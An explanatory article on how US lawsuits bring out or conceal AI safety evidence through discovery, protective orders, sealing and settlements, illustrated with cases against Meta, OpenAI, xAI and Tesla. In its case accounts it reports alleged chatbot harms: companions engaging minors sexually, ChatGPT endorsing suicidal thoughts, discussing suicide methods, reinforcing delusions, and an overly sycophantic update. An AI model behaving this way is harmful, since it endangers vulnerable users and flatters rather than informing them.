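# How lawsuits disclose or hide evidence about AI safety: discovery, sealed court records and confidential settlements

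## How a lawsuit brings evidence out and where it can be hidden

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and data and to give testimony before any trial, a stage called discovery. When the defendant is an AI company, discovery can reach safety evidence, meaning records that bear on whether an AI system is dangerous, such as test results, incident reports, chat logs and internal warnings. Plaintiffs can rarely get these records any other way.

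AI companies release some safety evidence voluntarily. The larger developers publish system cards, which report how a new model did in testing, and several let outside evaluators examine their models on agreed terms. But the company writes the system card and has a large say in what the evaluators see. In discovery, an opponent picks the questions and a judge can punish a refusal to answer, so the answers can include emails that weren't written for publication.

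A record that a company hands over in a lawsuit may still not become public. During discovery, the court can issue a protective order that limits who may see or use the material exchanged. If someone later files the record with the court, a sealing order can close it to the public. A confidential settlement can end the case with a promise that the parties will not disclose the terms, and often not the underlying facts either. Which of these matters depends mostly on how far the record has moved through the case, as following a single document shows.

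### The path of one warning

Safety staff at Meta warned that the company's AI companions, chatbots made for personal conversation, were capable of sexual interactions and that minors would have access to them. IBTimes UK, in *Meta's Romance AI Companions Can Talk to Minors About Sex*, dates the warnings to January 2024. The public learned of them two years later through a lawsuit.

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiff says the defendant did wrong. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed one against Meta in December 2023, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Complaints are normally public as soon as they are filed. After eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 14 October 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) linked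 to all eight complaints within days. But a complaint contains accusations, and the plaintiff can support them only with what it found without the court's help. New Mexico's complaint could not have quoted the chatbot warnings because, by IBTimes UK's dating, the staff had not yet written them.

The state then used discovery to obtain internal emails and messages from Meta, according to a Reuters report published by Aaj TV, *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. At this stage, the two sides, their lawyers and the experts they hire hold the material. A judge may, for "good cause", grant a protective order that bars the receiving side from giving the material to a reporter or posting it online.

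Then the state filed some of the messages with the court, and they became public on 26 January 2026. The next day, *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved minors' access to the companions despite the warnings. Meta disputed the state's account of the messages. The state's lawyers had chosen which messages to file with the aim of winning the case. People who read the court file saw more than Meta had volunteered but much less than the lawyers had seen.

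The most important reason parties file evidence is to support a motion, which is a request that the judge decide something. A motion for summary judgment, for instance, asks the judge to decide the case without a trial because the evidence supports only one outcome, and the lawyers attach that evidence as exhibits. Anyone can read the exhibits unless the judge seals them, which in most federal courts requires "compelling reasons".

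The New Mexico case went to trial before a jury. In opening statements on 9 February 2026, Meta's lawyer argued that the company had deceived nobody, because it had repeatedly told parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards (*Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). At a trial, the public hears the company's answer as well as the accusation, and lawyers can question witnesses about what a document meant.

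Most cases end well before that. If a private plaintiff had held the same messages and settled in December 2025, a month before the filing, the messages would never have entered the court file. A settlement clause could also have kept the plaintiff from talking about them.

| Stage | Who can see the warning | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Usually only the company; the public can read the complaint, which may not mention the warning | A sealing order, if the complaint quotes confidential records |
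| Discovery | Both sides, their lawyers and experts | A protective order |
| Motion | Anyone who looks up the court file | A sealing order |
| Trial | Anyone in the courtroom, and anyone who reads the press reports | A sealing order on the exhibit |
| Settlement | Whoever has already seen it | A settlement clause, with any protective order still covering unfiled copies |

### Why filing a document changes its status

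The same email can be secret while it is in a lawyer's files and become public once it is a court exhibit. This is mostly due to two U.S. Supreme Court decisions.

The case on discovery began when Rhinehart, the leader of a religious group called the Aquarian Foundation, sued the Seattle Times and another Washington State newspaper for defamation and invasion of privacy. The group had fewer than 1,000 members and taught that a medium could speak with the dead. The newspapers used discovery to demand the names of its donors and members. The trial judge ordered the group to identify five years of donors and to give enough membership information to support its claim that membership had fallen. He at first refused a protective order because he found the group's fears too vague. After the group submitted sworn statements describing threats and assaults, he barred the newspapers from publishing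 the donor, membership and financial information or using it for anything except the case.

The newspapers argued that this violated their freedom of speech. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984). The Court reasoned that the newspapers had the information only because court rules forced the group to surrender it, so limiting its use did not raise the same fear of censorship as an ordinary ban on publishing. Pretrial questioning had never been open to the public. Much of what it turns up has little to do with the dispute, and some of it can damage people who are not parties. The order also left the newspapers free to print the same names if they learned them from another source.

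If the lawyers in a case hold an AI company's internal warning under a protective order, they cannot give it to the press. The reasoning in *Seattle Times* does not apply to a reporter who gets the same warning from a former employee, because the reporter did not obtain it through discovery.

The facts of the case strongly favored secrecy because they involved private donors and threats of physical harm. The Court held that a protective order is constitutional if a judge has found good cause, the order covers only pretrial discovery, and it does not restrict information obtained from other sources. A corporation trying to keep a safety memo secret is in a different position, and the Court did not hold that such a memo deserves protection. Whether judges actually look for good cause is a separate question.

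Six years earlier, in *Nixon v. Warner Communications, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a "general right to inspect and copy" court records. The case arose from the 1974 trial of President Nixon's former advisers over the Watergate cover-up, where jurors, reporters and the public heard some 22 hours of White House recordings and the judge had transcripts handed out. Broadcasters then asked to copy the tapes. Unlike English practice at the time, the right recognised by the Court does not require a person to own the document or need it for a lawsuit. Wanting to keep an eye on public bodies is reason enough. The Court also listed some limits that companies still rely on, including one for business information that might harm a litigant's competitive standing.

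The court then refused the broadcasters' request for the tapes, mainly because Congress had set up a separate route for releasing presidential recordings. Lawyers still cite the decision for its presumption that the public may see court files unless someone gives a good enough reason to keep them closed.

Courts treat the two kinds of material differently for partly historical and partly practical reasons. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, a study of secrecy in the federal courts, explain that discovery is broad and brings in many irrelevant documents. When a lawyer chooses one of them to attach to a motion, that choice suggests the document matters. The document may also influence the judge's decision, which the public cannot evaluate without seeing what it was based on. A document filed to influence a judge's decision is called a judicial record, and the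 presumption of access applies to it once it is filed.

Lawyers often file documents in arguments about discovery, for example to show that the other side is withholding something. Some courts treat these documents almost as if they had never been filed. The federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Meta have their headquarters, does not apply its usual strict test for sealing to papers attached to a discovery motion that is unrelated to the merits of the case. A safety warning could therefore be in a court's files and still be fairly easy to keep secret.

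The source of the public's right of access is also unsettled. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution gives the public a right to attend criminal trials. It has never directly decided whether that right extends to civil trials, although six of the eight justices in the leading criminal case indicated that it would, according to the *Open Courts Compendium* of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Stokes (2026) reports in *Why Are Judges Hiding Judicial Records from the Public?* that some appeals courts base access to court records on the First Amendment, at least for certain filings, while others base it only on judge-made common law, which gives weaker protection.

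The presumption of public access can still decide a case about AI evidence. Survivors of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, along with victims' families and the provincial government, are suing OpenAI over its dealings with the 18-year-old shooter, who used ChatGPT and killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI fought to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed, but on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that it had not shown specific, compelling reasons to do so, The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She ordered the logs released on 8 December with narrow redactions, withholding the conversations about weapons and explosives. The public would have had no comparable right to the logs if they had stayed in the lawyers' discovery files.

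### Fewer trials, and more weight on filings

Trials used to bring out much of the evidence in lawsuits. In 1938, when the modern federal rules of civil procedure took effect, trials resolved roughly 20 percent of federal civil cases, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's *The Diminished Trial*. By 1990 the figure was 4.3 percent. In the year to September 2025, federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases, and only 1,681 of them, or 0.4 percent, ended during or after a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4. U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated*.

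That last number is low partly because 162,125 of the closed cases were personal injury suits of a single type, between citizens of different states, and only 115 of those reached trial. Without them, the rate would be about 0.6 percent, which is still very low. The count leaves out state courts, where New Mexico tried its case against Meta.

*The Visible Trial*, George and Yoon's study of federal filings from 1980 to 2019, confirms that trials fell steadily, in number and as a share of cases, but argues that judges still resolve many disputes by ruling on motions. If a judge decides a case on written motions, the exhibits may be the only safety evidence the public ever sees. Sealing them therefore withholds more from the public than it would have in 1938, when a trial was much more likely to follow. A case that settles before anyone files a serious motion may leave little on the public record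 beyond the complaint. In the same federal count, 60,674 cases closed without any court action.

### What openness and secrecy each protect

The simplest argument for open court records is that people get hurt by dangers already described in sealed ones. In October 2000, nine-year-old Gus Barber died on a family hunting trip in Montana when his mother released the safety on a Remington Model 700 rifle and it fired. Twelve years earlier, 85 miles away, the same model had gone off and shot a boy in both legs. His family sued, and the federal court in Montana sealed the record. Engstrom and colleagues recount that it included evidence that Remington had known of the defect for decades. Gus's father believes his son might be alive without the secrecy. The Barbers might not have heard about an open file in another town, but a reporter, a regulator or another injured family's lawyer could have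 found it and warned others.

Protective orders can do similar harm earlier in a case. Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project* describes lawsuits in which discovery showed that Yamaha knew one of its off-road vehicles tended to flip over, but this evidence stayed confidential while the vehicle remained on sale.

Secrecy also hurts regulators, who cannot act on a pattern they have not seen, and later victims, whose lawyers must pay to obtain the same documents again. This repetition could be especially wasteful with an AI system, because millions of people use the same model and an internal test that matters in one family's case may matter in hundreds of others.

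Secrecy also protects legitimate interests, and not only those of companies. Chat logs hold some of the most private things people write, and the person suing may be a parent who does not want a dead child's conversations in the newspapers. In *Seattle Times*, the U.S. Supreme Court took seriously the concern that people would give up good claims to avoid that kind of exposure. Companies have trade secrets that a competitor could use. Protective orders can also make discovery cheaper and get evidence to the plaintiff sooner, because a company that knows its documents will stay with the lawyers has less reason to fight over each one. Confidentiality can also help settle a case, because a defendant may pay more, or pay earlier, to keep the matter private.

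Defenders of the present system have also denied that it does the harm critics describe. The law professor Arthur Miller argued in 1991 that nobody had produced evidence that court secrecy posed significant risks to public health or safety. Others suspected plaintiffs' lawyers of wanting to use the threat of publicity as leverage. That suspicion may sometimes be fair, but it has no bearing on whether a rifle is defective. Miller's demand for evidence is hard to meet because outsiders cannot read the cases that would supply it. The Remington and Yamaha cases are known because some information eventually came out, so they don't show how common such cases are.

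Balancing secrecy against public access is hard in practice because both sides of a lawsuit can want secrecy. The company wants to avoid attention, the plaintiff may accept secrecy to get the documents or the money, and no lawyer represents the people who might use the product later. The judge is supposed to weigh the public's interest before sealing a record, even when neither party objects. Outsiders such as newspapers can ask to join a case and argue for opening the file, a procedure called intervention, but they first have to suspect that it contains something worth reading.

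## Preserving and requesting evidence about an AI system

A lawyer can obtain only records that still exist, and has to know enough to ask for them. Both conditions are harder to meet with a chatbot than with a physical product such as a rifle. The company can change the chatbot overnight without the user noticing, and either of them may delete the conversations that make up much of the evidence.

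### Which records to ask for

Chat logs are the obvious place to start, because they show what the system told a particular person. Lawyers need other records to learn why it answered as it did and whether anyone at the company had foreseen the danger.

| Record | What it can prove |
|---|---|
| Chat logs | What the user and the system wrote, in what order, and whether the system suggested getting help |
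| System prompts (standing instructions that the company gives the model) | Which behaviour the company asked for |
| Model versions, with their settings and filters | Which product the user had on a given day, and how it behaves when an expert tests it again |
| Safety tests | Which hazards the company looked for, how often the model failed, and when the company knew |
| Launch approvals | Who decided to release the model, and which results they had in front of them |
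| Account-ban decisions | That the company had identified a user as dangerous, and what it did next |
| Incident tickets and abuse reports | How many similar complaints came earlier, and how staff handled them |
| Staff messages | What employees believed about a risk, and whether managers overruled them |

Lawyers can easily overlook the need to preserve the version of the model involved in a case. A chatbot's answer depends on the trained model, the system prompt, the filters around it and some deliberate randomness, so an expert who reruns a conversation will probably get a different answer. The expert can still rerun it a thousand times and report how often the answer is dangerous, but only if the company has kept the same model and settings. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind many of the injury claims against it, from ChatGPT. Withdrawing a model doesn't destroy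 it, but a request for only "documents" may not require the company to keep a working copy.

A lawsuit by a woman using the name Jane Doe suggests that account decisions can reveal what a company knew about a user. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026) that OpenAI's safety systems flagged her ex-boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025, and that the company deactivated it. OpenAI upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed the decision the next day and apologised to him. In November she reported him to OpenAI as her stalker. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more.

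Doe learned of the ban only because the man blind-copied her on his emails to OpenAI. The emails give the dates but don't identify who reviewed the account, what that person had read, or why the decision changed. Ban reviews and incident tickets record that kind of information. Doe asked a San Francisco court to make OpenAI preserve and hand over the man's complete chat logs. By then, OpenAI's lawyers had agreed to suspend his account while they reviewed the matter.

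Records of launch approvals and safety tests are relevant to a different accusation, that a company released a model too early. Cedric Lacey, whose 17-year-old son Amaurie died by suicide in June 2025, alleges that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and bypassed meaningful safety testing, according to *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing him. OpenAI's internal records could confirm or refute this. Such records need careful reading, because a company that tests thoroughly will have more alarming results on file than one that hardly tests.

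### The duty to keep records

Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep the records relevant to it. This duty can begin well before a complaint arrives, such as when a family's lawyer writes to the company about a death. The company then has to suspend routine deletion of the relevant records and tell the employees who hold them to keep them. Plaintiffs have the same duty, and they usually know about the coming lawsuit first.

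Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can penalize a party for losing electronic records only if the party should have kept them and lost them because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and only if other discovery cannot restore or replace them. If the loss has hurt the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting lawyers tell the jury about the missing records.

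Harsher penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information; even serious carelessness is not enough. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable, instruct the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case by dismissal or default judgment. An AI company that routinely deletes staff messages after a week, and stops when it should expect a lawsuit, has not broken its duty to preserve evidence, even though any warnings in the deleted messages are lost.

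State courts apply their own rules. California judges, who are handling many of the ChatGPT injury cases, can also impose sanctions ranging from fines to ending the case.

### xAI's disappearing messages

Elon Musk's AI company xAI and his social media company X Corp. sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that building ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out competitors such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. It is a competition case, but its dispute over evidence could arise in any lawsuit against an AI company whose executives use disappearing messages.

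In a brief filed on 2 February, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of relevant documents. Its main evidence was a sworn statement by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. By his account, Musk set messages between the two of them to delete within a week, and executives set shorter times for more sensitive information. He did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI was already suing OpenAI in another case. OpenAI asked the judge to order xAI to stop using disappearing messages for business and to appoint a neutral forensic inspector, leaving heavier sanctions for later.

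By OpenAI's account, xAI and X at first objected that questions about disappearing messages were irrelevant. They later denied having sent any such messages on relevant matters, on the basis that they were not currently aware of any. OpenAI replied, reasonably, that nobody can find a message that has deleted itself. OpenAI's own evidence also has a weakness, because the witness had since joined the company and his statement about Musk's motive was his understanding from dealing with Musk.

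The court had not ruled on the accusation when 9to5Mac reported it. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray, who handles discovery disputes for the district judge in charge of the case, ordered the plaintiffs to produce relevant documents from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX email by 3 June (*Order*, US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026). He set the same deadline for text messages and messages on XChat, X's own service, which the plaintiffs' lawyers said they were still gathering. In late May OpenAI told the court it had received 10 emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and no Signal or XChat messages, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026).

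The district judge then overruled the plaintiffs' objections to Ray's order (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails*, 2026). These rulings determine where xAI must search, without finding that it destroyed anything. In September, xAI and X asked to drop their claims against Apple without disclosing any terms, while the claims against OpenAI continued (Constantin, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, 2026).

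### Tesla's crash data

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the missing evidence was found. The case concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle after the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

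The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the data that the car had recorded just before the impact, but Tesla said it did not have it. According to an August 2025 report in The Washington Post, an expert for the plaintiffs then examined a copy of the memory from the car's computer and found traces showing that the car had sent crash data to Tesla within minutes of the collision. Tesla then found the data on its servers. A lawyer for Tesla told the newspaper that the company had not thought it had the data, and he described its handling of the matter as clumsy. The plaintiffs' side believed that Tesla had hidden the data.

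On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The jury decided whether Autopilot was defective and whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately, not whether Tesla had concealed evidence.

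The case also shows a limit of Rule 37(e), which covers only lost information that a party cannot restore or replace. Once Tesla's copy surfaced, the data was no longer lost, and other rules govern a party that has a record and fails to produce it. The plaintiffs learned of the upload because the car held a trace of it. A chatbot user usually has no such trace, because the detailed records of what the system did are on the company's computers.

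### Relevance, proportionality and privilege

Rule 26(b)(1) limits discovery to information that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". To judge proportionality, a court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the discovery would help resolve the issues, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit. Several of these factors favour a family suing over a death, because the issue is grave and the company holds nearly all the information. The company's best argument is normally that the request is too burdensome, especially when it covers millions of other people's conversations.

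Relevance depends on what the lawsuit is about, so important safety evidence can remain undisclosed. In the Texas case, xAI and X asked for every document about Apple's internal policies on employees' use of AI chatbots. They argued that Apple had praised the safety of OpenAI's products in public while restricting them at work. Judge Ray ordered Apple to hand over the policies but not other documents about them, because a company might sensibly limit all AI tools, including the safest one. The same documents might have been central to a lawsuit claiming that Apple had failed to warn customers.

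The court also refused to order OpenAI to search the files of Jan Leike, who once co-led its work on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The court's reasons, quoted by 9to5Mac, included the timing of his departure and the fact that he was not involved in the Apple project. Leike may well have had some of the most informative safety records at OpenAI.

Lawyers also have to justify whose files they want. Ray made Apple search the files of its software chief, Craig Federighi, a likely decision-maker on the ChatGPT integration. But Ray refused to add the chief executive, Tim Cook, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Cook was likely to have relevant evidence that nobody else could supply. A family that wants a chief executive's messages about a model launch would have a stronger request if it first established that the chief executive made the decision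 to launch.

Privilege can shield even clearly relevant records from disclosure. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. In a copyright case brought by authors, OpenAI requested the prompts that the authors' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT, including tests that did not help their claims. The law firm Akin Gump reports that the judge protected the unhelpful tests because the prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking, but required disclosure of the prompts and outputs behind the results that the complaint relied on. Law360's *After Dismissing UCL Claim, Judge Relieves Plaintiffs Of ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that quoting some results did not waive protection for the rest.

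OpenAI lost that argument, but AI companies can use the same principle. If a company's lawyers commission tests after an injury to prepare a defence, the company can claim protection for the results. It would struggle to do so for routine testing before a launch, because it would have run those tests with or without a lawsuit. Copying a lawyer on an email does not by itself make the email privileged.

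### The fight over ChatGPT logs in Manhattan

The leading precedent on chat logs comes from a copyright case in federal court in Manhattan, in which The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their work to train AI models. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles or gave readers a substitute for them.

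In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. One ChatGPT user asked to join the lawsuit to object, but Wang turned him down. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The court later ended the duty to keep newly deleted chats, effective late September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

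The publishers next wanted OpenAI to give them the logs, which is much more intrusive than preserving them. They had originally asked for 1.4 billion logs, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying information removed. The sample left out temporary chats, deleted chats and chats by business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise.

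OpenAI said that nearly all of these conversations had nothing to do with the publishers, and offered to run searches itself and hand over the matches. Wang rejected the offer, and Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The judges reasoned that conversations containing no copied articles could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. They addressed privacy concerns by citing the reduced number of logs, the removal of identifying details and the protective order that kept the logs confidential. Stein distinguished the logs from secretly recorded phone calls because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He also held that a court does not have to choose the least intrusive form of discovery.

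Using software to strip out names and phone numbers only partly answers the privacy concern, because people tell chatbots about their jobs, illnesses and marriages in enough detail that a reader might still recognise them. Anderson Kill noted that it was unclear how thorough the removal had been.

The dispute also involved logs beyond the 20 million. On 11 February 2026, just before discovery closed, a judge ordered OpenAI to quickly clarify the scope and status of another alleged store of ChatGPT logs, according to *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes* (Whitford, 2026). Outsiders often don't know which records an AI company has, so a plaintiff may need one round of discovery to learn what to request in the next.

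Discovery about chatbots can also extend beyond the logs to employees' private messages. OpenAI told Wang that it did not control its employees' direct messages on X, because California law bars employers from asking for access to workers' social media accounts. She still ordered the company to produce some of those messages, the SDNY Blog reports.

### How large a sample has to be

A family suing over one death mainly needs the chats of the person who died. A sample of everyone's chats is useful for finding out how often the system does the same thing to other people.

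Suppose a harmful pattern occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 300,000 conversations will contain three examples on average, with about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99999^300,000). One example is enough to show that the pattern exists, but three are too few to measure its frequency well. A sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples, give or take 30, which is enough for a decent estimate.

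Someone still has to find those 200 conversations. Software that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations would also return about 20,000 false alarms, which people would have to read. Keyword searches would produce a shorter list but would miss any harm the lawyers hadn't thought to describe.

A larger sample does not correct for missing chats. Suppose users delete 5% of their ordinary conversations but half of the harmful ones, perhaps out of shame. The surviving logs then contain the pattern at only 0.50/0.95 of its true rate, and the sample of 20 million has about 105 examples instead of 200. If users delete 90% of the harmful conversations, about 21 remain. A company could report either figure honestly and still badly underestimate the risk. Deletions can also lead to an overestimate, because someone who dies after a harmful conversation cannot delete it.

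Stein's inference about infringers who delete their chats concerned this kind of bias. Yet the sample excluded deleted chats, and most of the deleted chats from the sample period were probably gone before the preservation order of May 2025. The sample also excluded temporary chats, which a person who wants to leave no trace would choose.

The sample's dates would also be a problem for the injury cases, because it stops in November 2024, about six months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. It therefore misses the update that OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. A random sample of single conversations can also hide a user's decline over months, unless researchers can use the logs to link each anonymous user's conversations.

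### The injury cases in San Francisco

These questions now matter most in the coordinated lawsuits over ChatGPT and self-harm. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The cases came from several counties, and the court found that they raised common questions, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the proceeding as JCCP 5431.

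The request to coordinate discussed eight of the cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by a hearing in late July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The judge had only begun to plan how the litigation would proceed. The plaintiffs can cite the Manhattan rulings to show that another judge found a request for millions of logs manageable, although those rulings do not bind a California state court. With a single judge in charge, OpenAI can argue about its GPT-4o test results once instead of in every county.

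The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. They sued that August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed suicide methods with him and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. It filed his chat transcripts under seal. The Raines could quote the chats before discovery because they had his phone, unlike Jane Doe, who was frightened by conversations in someone else's account.

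Discovery also lets the company request private information about the family. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of attendees at Adam's memorial, along with videos, photographs and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". OpenAI could argue that it was relevant because mourners may know about other causes of Adam's distress, and because wrongful death damages in California depend partly on the relationship the parents lost. But the list would also make grieving friends and teachers possible witnesses. A judge can refuse or narrow such a request, but the family has to contest it first, and another family that hears about it may decide not to sue.

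## Protective orders that keep discovery confidential

A grieving family and the company it is suing can each ask a judge to keep what they hand over in discovery confidential. In federal court, Rule 26(c) lets a judge protect a party or anyone else from "annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense" if there is "good cause". The judge can forbid a discovery request altogether, or allow it and limit who sees the answer. California's state courts, where many of the ChatGPT injury cases are, have a similar rule.

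Without a protective order, a plaintiff who receives a company's internal warning in discovery may generally show it to anyone. To keep the warning confidential, the company has to show good cause for an order.

Federal appeals courts differ on what a party must show to get a protective order. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024), a study of protective orders in the federal courts, reports that four appeals courts require specific facts about the harm disclosure would cause. Two weigh the parties' interest in secrecy against the public's interest in the information, and three, including the court that covers California, apply both tests. *Contracting for Confidential Discovery* (Endo, 2020) describes a leading decision under which judges consider, among other things, whether the information matters to public health and safety and whether sharing it with other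 litigants would be fair and efficient. Under those factors, a company should find it harder to keep a chatbot's failed suicide-risk tests confidential than its source code.

Often nobody opposes the company's request for a protective order, because the two sides draft a stipulated order together and ask the judge to sign it. Three federal appeals courts require the judge to look for good cause even then. Two, again including the one that covers California, let the judge sign based on the parties' agreement alone, and the company has to prove good cause only if someone later challenges the secrecy. In 1995 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, rejected an amendment that would have let the parties' agreement replace good cause.

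### The order in the authors' cases against OpenAI

The book authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to an order of this kind, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed it on 19 March 2025, a day after the lawyers did. It modified an earlier order, so she may already have known most of the terms. She found good cause based on the parties' own statement that discovery would include documents whose disclosure would cause harm.

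Each side labels its own documents, and the label determines who on the other side may read them.

| Label | What qualifies | Who on the other side may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Anything that Rule 26(c) would protect | Outside lawyers, experts, and staff who need it for the case |
| Attorneys' eyes only | "Extremely sensitive" material, if disclosure risks serious harm that milder limits could not prevent | Outside lawyers, designated in-house lawyers and vetted experts |
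| Source code | Code, formulas and detailed designs that meet the same test | Outside lawyers and up to three vetted outside experts |

The middle tier has an odd effect when the plaintiff is a person rather than a rival business. If an injury case used the same terms, a mother could not read an "attorneys' eyes only" memo about the chatbot she blames for her son's death. Her lawyer could not summarise it for her, because the order also covers summaries, but he could still advise her on whether to settle.

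Source code has the tightest rules. Anyone inspecting it must give five business days' notice, leave any phone outside, and work on a computer with no network connection. They may take notes but may not copy any code. The company's staff may watch from outside the room. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for inspecting OpenAI's training data in a California copyright case. The Manhattan order's definition of source code also includes engineering specifications that describe an algorithm in detail, so a document on how a safety filter works might qualify.

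Lawyers must normally certify that any expert who will see material in either of the two higher confidentiality tiers has never worked for OpenAI or a direct competitor, defined as any company that develops AI models, tools or services for the public. Many of the people best able to interpret a safety test have worked for such a company. Lawyers can still propose one of them, but they must name the expert and explain why they can't certify, and OpenAI then has ten days to ask the judge to block the disclosure.

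A party that thinks a label is wrong can challenge it at any time. The two sides must discuss the challenge within seven days, and if they still disagree, they take the dispute to the judge. But the order sets no deadline for the company to defend the label in court.

The filing rules favour the company less. Nobody may file a document under seal without first asking permission, and the side that marked it confidential has five business days to give reasons for sealing it. The parties agreed that there is no presumption in favour of sealing, because filed records have to meet a stricter test. When their summary judgment briefs were due in September 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein signed a further stipulated order on redacting them, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order as briefing for summary judgment commences* (2026).

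Recipients may use marked material only to pursue, defend or settle this litigation. Suppose an author's lawyer, searching for evidence about pirated books, found a message in which OpenAI staff warned that a model was encouraging self-harm. If OpenAI had marked the message confidential, the lawyer could not give it to a regulator or to the families suing in San Francisco unless OpenAI agreed or a judge changed the order. A wilful breach could put the lawyer in contempt of court.

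The lawyer would have to return or destroy the message within 60 days of the end of the case, including appeals. Lawyers may keep archive copies of court papers, exhibits and their own work, but the order still applies. The order makes no exception for regulators. OpenAI would keep the original but could delete it once no other duty required the company to keep it.

### Marking everything or reading everything

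This is a blanket order: the judge approves the labels and the procedure, and the parties apply them. A particularised order covers only the documents or categories it lists. It fits the good cause requirement better, but becomes expensive when a company produces millions of files.

OpenAI had agreed to review up to 667,000 documents by July 2025, according to a letter from the news publishers cited in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI Inc* (Wang, 2025). At one minute each, that would take about 11,100 hours, or a year's work for five and a half lawyers. Reviewing five million files at the same pace would take about 83,000 hours and cost $5 million at $60 an hour. If the parties disagreed about only 1% of those files and a judge spent two minutes on each disputed file, that would take the judge about 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

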